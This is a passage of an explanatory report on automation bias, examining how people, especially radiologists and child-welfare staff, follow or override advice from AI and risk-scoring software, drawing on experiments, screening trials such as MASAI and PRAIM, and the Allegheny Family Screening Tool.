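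Suppose the doctor is right on 75% of cases of either kind. If she follows the advice when the score is 90% and uses her own judgement when it is 65%, she will be right on 54 + 30 = 84 cases, more than either she or the software would get right alone. But the cases that are hard for the software may be hard for her too. If she is right on only 60% of them, the same policy gives 54 + 24 = 78, and she would do better to follow all the advice. Even a calibrated score leaves 6 errors among the 60 confident cases, and it encourages her to accept them.

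*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the three signals in an experiment with 272 online participants. Each participant judged whether 40 people in California earned more than $80,000, using facts such as age, education and working hours, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The model advising them was right on 80% of the cases. To show its record on similar cases, the researchers trained a second model to group people by where the first tended to make mistakes, then displayed the share of each group that the first model had classified correctly.

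| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Advice and confidence in the single case | 82.5% |
| Advice, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without advice. But the researchers collected data from the unadvised group separately and randomly assigned participants only among the other four, so the group given advice alone is the fairer comparison. Participants shown the confidence score did 3.5 points better than that group, and those shown the record on similar cases did 2.5 points better. Judging by the standard errors, the 2.5-point difference could be due to chance.

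Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that both signals, the software's confidence score and its record on similar cases, were low on half of its errors and misleadingly high on the other half. When the signals were low, the odds that participants followed the wrong advice were 39% lower with the confidence score, and 45% lower with the record, than with advice alone. When the signals were misleadingly high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score, and 1.9 times as high with the record, as with advice alone. The effects of the two signals did not differ significantly in either situation. Participants used both signals to decide when to follow the advice.

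*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), published in a medical journal, returns to the same experiment and recommends that clinical software show the AI's record on similar cases. It describes this record as especially valuable when the AI is "wrong but confident". The 2025 results give this claim only limited support. Participants who saw the record followed confident errors more often than those who saw the advice alone. They did so somewhat less often than participants who saw a confidence score, but that difference could have been due to chance. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about doctors.

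Another problem with records on similar cases in medicine is that some patients resemble few others. If the software was right for 33 of 40 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 91%.

People respond strongly to confidence scores. In the loan and job experiments, with 242 participants, Cau and Spano found that high confidence nearly tripled the odds of a correct decision when the software was right. When participants saw a general summary of the model, correct decisions rose from about 49% to 73%. Part of the rise may occur because applications that the software classifies confidently are probably easier for people too.

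### Briefing the user

Briefing users beforehand takes less time than adding a step to every case. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to preselect job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Beforehand, one group read general information, a second read about possible system errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. The group that read about errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but the group that read about responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also tended to select more suitable applicants, although this is only a correlation.

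This fits the earlier cockpit experiments, in which training about types of error reduced commission errors but making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Unlike a reminder of responsibility, a warning about how a system fails gives people something to look for.

### Withholding advice

Software can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 online participants, who each estimated, for 50 defendants, the risk that the defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. After a participant entered an estimate, the software showed the algorithm's estimate only if a model trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions predicted that it would probably be better than the participant's.

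The model showed advice in 37% of cases. Forecasts were scored as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect forecast scores 1. Participants scored 0.781 with this selective advice, 0.770 when they always saw the advice after answering, and 0.719 with no advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

Acceptance rose much more than accuracy. Participants accepted 73.5% of the selective advice, compared with 30.5% of the constant advice. But when the software chose the cases at random, they still accepted 68.3%, and their score was only 0.755. Most of the increase in acceptance therefore did not depend on good timing, and higher acceptance did not guarantee better estimates.

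Selective advice also changed the type of error participants made. They wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who complied as likely to violate their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who did violate them, compared with 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does.

Withholding advice on some decisions may make users who rate their own skills highly more likely to accept later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 participants eight decisions about personal finance. For half the participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. They had been told that it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the roughly 30% of participants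 who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of that later advice was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the others, it was 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so higher acceptance does not show that people got better at spotting errors. The comparison group also had a reason to be irritated, because on two decisions the AI recommended a second good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. Sparing the self-rated experts this unnecessary advice may have mattered more than the silence itself.

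Selective advice brings back the risk of omission errors. A doctor who knows that the software gives advice only when it can help may take the absence of advice as a sign that her answer is right, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not flag.

### Time and goodwill

Participants in the dropout study took 16.4 minutes on average if they answered first and 13.8 minutes if they did not, a difference of about ten seconds per student. Noti and Chen's selective system also takes extra time, since users must enter an estimate for every case, including the majority for which they receive no advice. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to 100 decisions. Users could also lose goodwill toward the designer if they discovered that the software was not processing anything during the wait.

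Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. With the calibrated scores in the earlier example, a hospital could impose the 30-second wait only on the 40 cases marked 65% certain. The waits would take 20 minutes instead of 50 and cover 14 of the software's 20 errors. The doctor would get no pause before the other 6 errors, which the software had marked as 90% certain.

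## Reading mammograms with computer help

In breast cancer screening, a second radiologist provides a safeguard that does not depend on how confident the software is. In *double reading*, two radiologists separately judge each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. European guidelines recommend the practice, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries find it hard to sustain because they are short of experienced breast radiologists.

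In Germany, if either radiologist finds a mammogram suspicious, both attend a consensus conference on the case with a head radiologist. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women in the country's screening programme. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their case sent to a conference, 42 had to come back for further tests and 6 had cancer.

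Because one suspicious reader is enough to start a discussion, the first stage misses a cancer only if both readers miss it. Suppose each reader misses 20 of every 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, the second reader misses 20% of the 20 that the first missed, so the pair misses 4. If the second reader instead misses 60% of those 20, the pair misses 12, even though each reader still misses 20 of every 100. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, but software that shows both readers the same marks gives them another reason to make the same mistakes.

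Suppose the software marks 90 of the 100 cancers. Each reader now misses only 10% of the marked cancers but 60% of the unmarked ones, because the lack of a mark reassures them. Each reader therefore misses 9 + 6 = 15 cancers, down from 20. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the pair misses an average of 0.9 marked cancers (1% of 90) and 3.6 unmarked ones (36% of 10), for a total of 4.5. This is slightly more than the 4 they missed without help. In this example the software improves each reader's results but worsens the pair's, and an experiment that tests readers one at a time would not detect the pair's decline.

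### Marks on the film

US regulators approved the first *computer-aided detection* (CAD) system for mammograms in 1998. The software placed marks, called prompts, on spots that might be cancer, so that radiologists would overlook fewer of them. Some people hoped that one radiologist with CAD could replace two without it.

Radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before looking at the computer's prompts, which marked areas to check again. In the British study *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers noted any abnormalities, then opened the prompts and went back to the marked areas. They had practised on sets of films in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, to get them used to dismissing prompts.

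They needed the practice because most prompts were false. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested the software on earlier mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. It marked 90.9% of the cancers that the radiologists should have seen, but it marked 82% of the cancer-free cases too. With the prompts, radiologists recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free women, compared with 16.9% without prompts.

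Researchers worried more about cancers that the software missed, because these could lead readers to make omission errors. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers the films of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, together with the software's output. They chose the cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. The results were unexpected, so they showed the same films to 19 other readers without the output. The readers with CAD found significantly fewer cancers on average, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had failed to prompt.

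The readers in the two groups were different people, so differences in skill could account for some of the gap. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) looked at skill directly in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Prompts slightly helped the less able readers with easier cancers, but they made the most able readers more likely to miss difficult ones. An average over all readers and cancers can hide both effects.

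Two large American studies then examined CAD in ordinary screening. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted it. After adoption, biopsies rose by about a fifth, and the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The share of cancers found also rose, but that increase could have been due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging reported that most radiologists disputed the study, though prominent critics of its design agreed that misuse of the software was worrying. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms that 271 radiologists had read with and without CAD. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

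### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

Newer deep-learning software can suggest a rating for the whole examination as well as mark spots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that rating is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

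The last two columns below show the average accuracy the results would imply if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in those 40 mammograms, and if only 5% were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Average with 30% wrong | Average with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
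| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. However, a wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer, and some of the wrong suggestions were too high. Inexperienced radiologists followed these significantly more often than the other two groups did.

The experiment does not show whether the advice did more harm than good, because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 70% right unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 10 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 50. The advice would then lower their accuracy overall if more than 16% of it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, with the same starting point, the limit would be 33%. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the advice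 would have made the inexperienced group less accurate and the most experienced group slightly more accurate.

An error rate of 12 in 40 could also have changed how the radiologists behaved. They had more chances to become suspicious than they would with software that is rarely wrong, so each error by a better system might be more likely to mislead them. On the other hand, the ten correct suggestions at the start probably built trust. The experiment used only one error rate, so it can't show which effect was larger.

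AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 cases unaided, then judge them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%.

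Even among 14 healthy women whom the tool wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared more with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). In one example, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when working alone. When the tool displayed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, only two readers marked anything. Perhaps the others dismissed their own suspicions because the scores were low.

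Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the cancers that the tool missed (0.44 per second instead of 0.47). This 6% drop seems too small to fully explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the tumour but judged it less suspicious, much as the engineering students in the study by Manzey and colleagues opened the right readings without taking them in. The tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so we can't estimate its average effect in screening from this study either.

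Experience seems to protect readers better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without them.

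A system's accuracy can fall when it leaves the laboratory, although an error rate as high as 30% would be extreme for commercial screening software. The model used in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) had performed well on its test images of arm and hand bones, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, the mix of cases differed enough from the earlier data that the system's threshold needed resetting.

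### MASAI: one reader for most women

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software gave each woman in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

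*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection, recalls and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table's count of interval cancers comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

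| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With computer help, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, but made 83 more recalls. The increase in detection was statistically significant, but the increase in recalls was not. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) also describes, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with computer help and 5.1 without, a difference just short of significance.

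The result for interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher, and it did.

Finding more cancers is useful only if treating them early helps the women. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally likely to have cancer, so most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Twenty-three of the additional cancers were in situ, which means they had not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, although about half of these were high-grade. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would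 never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a system can improve screening overall even if it misleads readers when it is wrong. The Nottingham readers missed many of the cancers that their AI tool missed, but that test was designed so that nearly half of the tool's output was wrong.

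### PRAIM: an alert after the first judgement

The German study PRAIM kept both radiologists and added software, made by the company Vara, that divided examinations into three groups. The software labelled the least suspicious ones "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it showed an alert, called the *safety net*, only after the radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert, which marked the location of the suspected tumour. The software gave no advice on the remaining examinations.

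*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* used past mammograms to simulate an arrangement in which the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 1.0 point higher. When the AI decided every case alone, its sensitivity was 2.6 points lower than the radiologist's and its specificity was 2.0 points lower.

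In PRAIM, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms between July 2021 and February 2023. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that was not significant.

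The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could already see the "normal" labels in the list. Some read the "normal" cases with the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software could enlarge all four images at once. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, and several other methods gave similar results. Unmeasured differences between the groups could remain, and some of the work was done by authors affiliated with Vara.

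The records of the safety net are more informative than the averages, because they show what radiologists did with the advice:

- The software identified 3,959 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious.
- In 2,233 of these, a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious and saw the alert.
- Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts (48%) and rejected 1,156.
- The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

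About 38% of those recalled women had cancer, more than twice the usual proportion. According to Eisemann and colleagues, screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That claim may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist could have noticed some of them independently. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because that depends on which women develop cancer over the following two or three years.

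Radiologists could also make omission errors, because a "normal" label might encourage them to hurry. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for labelled examinations and 30 seconds for those without advice. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had classed as normal. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 such examinations. At that rate the AI group would have found about 36, so the labels may have led its radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the safety net helped to find.

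But the radiologists in the AI group recalled 1.2% of these women, compared with 1.1% in the other group, so they do not seem to have cleared them too readily. The difference in cancers may therefore be due to chance or to which examinations radiologists chose to read with the software.

Reading an image before seeing the computer's marks doesn't guarantee that people will examine an alert critically. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 emergency doctors in Turkey to judge chest X-rays before and after seeing an AI's marks. In 339 responses to subtle cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), doctors first said there was none. After the alert, they ordered a scan in 211 of these (62%). Every alert was right, so the study cannot show whether the doctors would have resisted a wrong one.

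### Who controls what

Radiologists decide whether to recall a woman in all of these designs, but the designs differ in how far the software can influence or replace a reader's judgement.

| Design | What the radiologist sees before judging | What the software can do without a radiologist's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion on every image (Dratsch) | A suggested rating | Nothing |
| Sorting by risk (MASAI) | Marks on suspicious findings | Leave a woman with one reader instead of two |
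| Alert after judgement (PRAIM) | A "normal" label on more than half of cases, otherwise nothing | Ask the radiologist to look again |
| Independent third reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | Nothing from the software | Send a case to the consensus conference |

When software shows a suggestion on every image, the radiologist keeps complete formal control, but the software can influence every judgement. It has less influence as an independent third reader, even though that role gives it more formal power. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and cases above a fixed risk score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The software could therefore make a mistake without influencing the first two readers. In the opening example, this arrangement would start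 from the 4% miss rate of two independent readers and reduce it by whatever the software catches, provided that the conference takes the cases the software flags seriously. It does not save any reading time, because both radiologists still read every case.

MASAI saves the most time, but it also reduces human independence the most. If a woman's score is 9 or below, only one reader examines her mammogram, and that reader can see the software's marks. This is a reasonable use of scarce radiologists if few cancers have low scores, since a second reading adds little when there is no cancer to find. But it relies on the score being right, because if the software ranks a cancer too low and the first reader misses it, there is no second reader to notice.

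Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the software classed as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15.0% lower. But the 20 cancers that radiologists found among these examinations in the AI group would have been missed.

### Correct judgements overturned

Average accuracy also does not show how often advice turned a right judgement into a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted such reversals in pathology, the study of tissue samples. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on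 the others. In each round, they worked under time pressure for half of the images.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. The AI improved performance overall, but in 7% of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger.

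The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, about 39 of 560, including the many cases in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The share must have been higher among cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Some reversals would probably have happened without any AI, because a person who estimates 24% one week may well estimate 27% two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

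The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. Those with more professional experience relied on it less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

A more accurate system leaves fewer opportunities for such reversals. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. In 477 of these (9.1%), a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it. Pathologists gave up a right diagnosis and matched the AI's wrong one in only 12 (0.2%). In another 81, the pathologist matched the AI's error but had also been wrong without it, so counting every shared error as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem.

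### Blame for disagreeing

A radiologist who rejects an alert also has to consider that, if the alert was right, the record will show that the software located the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the warning. Accepting a false alert causes an unnecessary recall, which is unpleasant for the woman but much less likely to end in a lawsuit. Fear of blame therefore pushes radiologists towards accepting alerts, whatever they think of the images.

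The order of reading can affect how much a radiologist is blamed, as well as the radiologist's judgement. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for reading the images once, after the AI's alert, than for reading them both before and after it. Reading the images before the alert is evidence that the radiologist formed an independent opinion, and the second reading shows that the radiologist reconsidered. PRAIM's safety net requires both readings whenever a radiologist has overlooked something that the software rates as highly suspicious. However, mock jurors do not hear a full trial, and their views matter mainly in countries where juries decide malpractice cases.

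The harm from defensive acceptance depends on how often the software raises an alert. If PRAIM's radiologists had also accepted the 1,156 alerts they rejected, and half of these had led to recalls, as half of the accepted alerts did, they would have recalled about 580 more women. That would have added 5% to the 11,603 recalls in the AI group. Radiologists could not have practised this way with the early CAD software that marked 82% of cancer-free cases, because they would have had to recall most of the healthy women they screened.

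## Overriding risk scores in child welfare and bail decisions

Overrides are harder to evaluate in public services than in medicine, because an official's decision changes what happens next. A radiologist who rejects an alert may learn within a few years whether the patient had cancer, but an official who closes a report of child neglect or keeps a defendant in jail may never learn whether that was right. In the United States, researchers have studied in detail a score for reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania and the scores that judges see when they set bail. Officials may override either kind of score, and their overrides have helped in some places and done harm in others.

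### A default that a supervisor can override

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child maltreatment. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. County staff can choose whether to investigate or close the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. An investigation may connect a family with services it needs, but it may also end with a court removing the child.

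Since August 2016, county staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a report about a child. The tool gives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. It calculates the score from county data on the people named in the report, such as earlier child-welfare cases, criminal records and use of public mental-health care. The first version had two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If one child scored 15 for foster care and 1 for a new report, and a sibling scored 3 and 10, staff saw 15.

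The two models predicted new reports and foster care placement, not maltreatment itself. A new report depends on who decides to call, and placement depends on the decisions of caseworkers and a judge.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening procedure. A call screener gathers information and forms a recommendation before running the tool and seeing its score. A supervisor then reads the report, the recommendation and the score together, and makes the final decision.

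A foster-care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in" message, meaning that the county should investigate by default. A supervisor can still close the report but has to document the reasons. The first version had no matching requirement for low scores, so staff could investigate those families without special approval. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors overrode the default for 21% of the children it covered. An earlier analysis of a shorter period, which used the messages staff actually saw, implies 34%.

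Allegheny County's Department of Human Services dates the tool's second version to December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019). This version stopped using data on welfare benefits, added birth records and the broad type of allegation, and introduced a matching default for closing low-risk reports. The tool was still in use in May 2024 (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), and a study published in July 2026 describes it as part of current practice.

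### When the score was wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault fed wrong inputs into some of the scores, because database queries returned zero for families that did have a record. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Showing staff wrong scores on purpose, as an experiment, would have been unethical. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study overrides by recalculating the scores that staff should have seen and comparing them with the decisions on 11,802 reports.

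Staff did take some account of the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, presumably because it had the same number of investigators, but it chose different reports to investigate. Among reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff also caught many of the scores that were too low. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county later provided services to more than half of these families, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

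Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that showed the mandatory message and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. The 57% is not a rate of commission errors, because some of these over-scored families may have needed an investigation anyway. Below the highest scores, staff investigated over-scored families about as often as correctly scored ones.

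The fault was unusually easy to catch. It lay between the database and the model, so staff could still read the correct entries in the database, much as Skitka's students could look at the gauges. Many staff had also learned to do the job without a score. The results therefore do not show that staff can catch the errors a model makes when its inputs are correct, or that people hired since the launch would do as well.

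The pattern could reflect good judgement, but it would also appear if workers read the file and ignored the score. Among families whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. If the mandatory message had a strong effect, staff should have investigated fewer of the families for whom it failed to appear. The message may therefore have mattered less than the rise from 58% to 71% suggests, unless the families affected by the fault differed in other ways.

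### Guessing at the reasons

The tool shows staff a score but no reasons for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of inputs might have helped staff find the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the records.

The county deliberately withheld the reasons for the scores because its administrators and the tool's designers worried that staff who knew what raised a score would alter their entries to get the result they wanted. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors to see how they coped without this information. Staff guessed scores before running the tool and informally bet on them. Some also ran it with and without a particular family member to see how the score changed.

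Many of their conclusions were right. For instance, they had noticed that repeated reports about a family raise the score. They also believed that larger families score higher. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but additional children lower it. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 and could not identify any change in the inputs.

Staff used these guesses to judge whether a score was too high. If separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute, staff would attribute the high score to the number of reports and discount it. In another case, they suspected that a father's record had raised the score, and they overrode the tool because they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff were in effect making their own explanations of the scores, and a wrong explanation could just as easily lead them to discount a sound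 warning.

Staff sometimes followed scores they did not believe. Managers held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory message, and some supervisors felt there was an unspoken limit on overrides. The designers had hoped that writing a justification would make people reflect, much like a cognitive forcing step, but supervisors had to write one only if they disagreed with the default. Some agreed with it to avoid work they considered pointless, which increased their reliance without increasing their trust.

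### Did overrides narrow the racial gap?

About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child. Critics feared that a model trained on public records would make such disparities worse. Cheng and colleagues compared the real decisions with an imaginary policy under which the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, repeated the calculations:

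| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

When staff used the tool, the gap was less than half what the tool alone would have produced, but only slightly smaller than before they had it.

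Cheng and colleagues think staff achieved this by judging each case in context and correcting for the tool's limits. In one case they watched, the family scored 20 after long use of public services, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in investigating. Staff also believed the tool scored poor families too high, since richer families use private therapists whose records the county doesn't receive. Black families tend to have more contact with public services, so discounting such scores would narrow the gap.

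The breakdown in the original paper suggests a simpler explanation. Staff investigated about 69% of Black children and 65% of white children who scored 15 or more, and about 45% and 40% of those who scored lower. (The 40% is calculated from the paper's totals, which are inconsistent with a percentage in its text.) Black children were therefore slightly more likely to be investigated than white children with the same recommendation. The overall gap narrowed because staff departed from the score so often, which pulls the two groups' rates together whatever the reason. If staff had investigated 67% of the high-scoring children and 42% of the others regardless of race, the gap in that data would have been 5 points instead of 9.

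This does not prove that staff treated Black families unfairly, because each band covers several scores and Black children in the top band were more likely to have reached the mandatory level. But a narrower gap is not evidence that staff corrected the tool case by case.

The corrected data also reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff using the tool were right for 46.5%. In the new analysis the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate. These figures depend on a rough standard, which counts an investigation as right if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months.

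Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the county never intended the tool to decide alone. Using data from 2010 to 2020, they compare the decisions staff made with the tool to those made before its launch. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. Most of the change occurred among high-scoring reports, where the default applied. Individual screeners' decisions also became more alike.

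Both comparisons can be right, because staff using the tool can produce a smaller gap than either the tool alone or staff without it. The 2026 study covers more years than Stapleton's table and checks for earlier trends, which may explain why it finds a larger improvement. But two of its three authors helped develop the tool, and because it compares a single county before and after the launch, it cannot rule out the effects of every other change.

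*Better Together?* (2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomized field experiment in another jurisdiction, where some child-protection workers had access to a risk score and others did not. Access narrowed the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children. The tool did not set a default decision, so information alone can have this effect, although only about 4% of the children in that system were Black.

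### Judges who went back to their old ways

After an arrest, an American judge sets the terms for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return to court or require cash bail, and defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. Many states give judges a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence.

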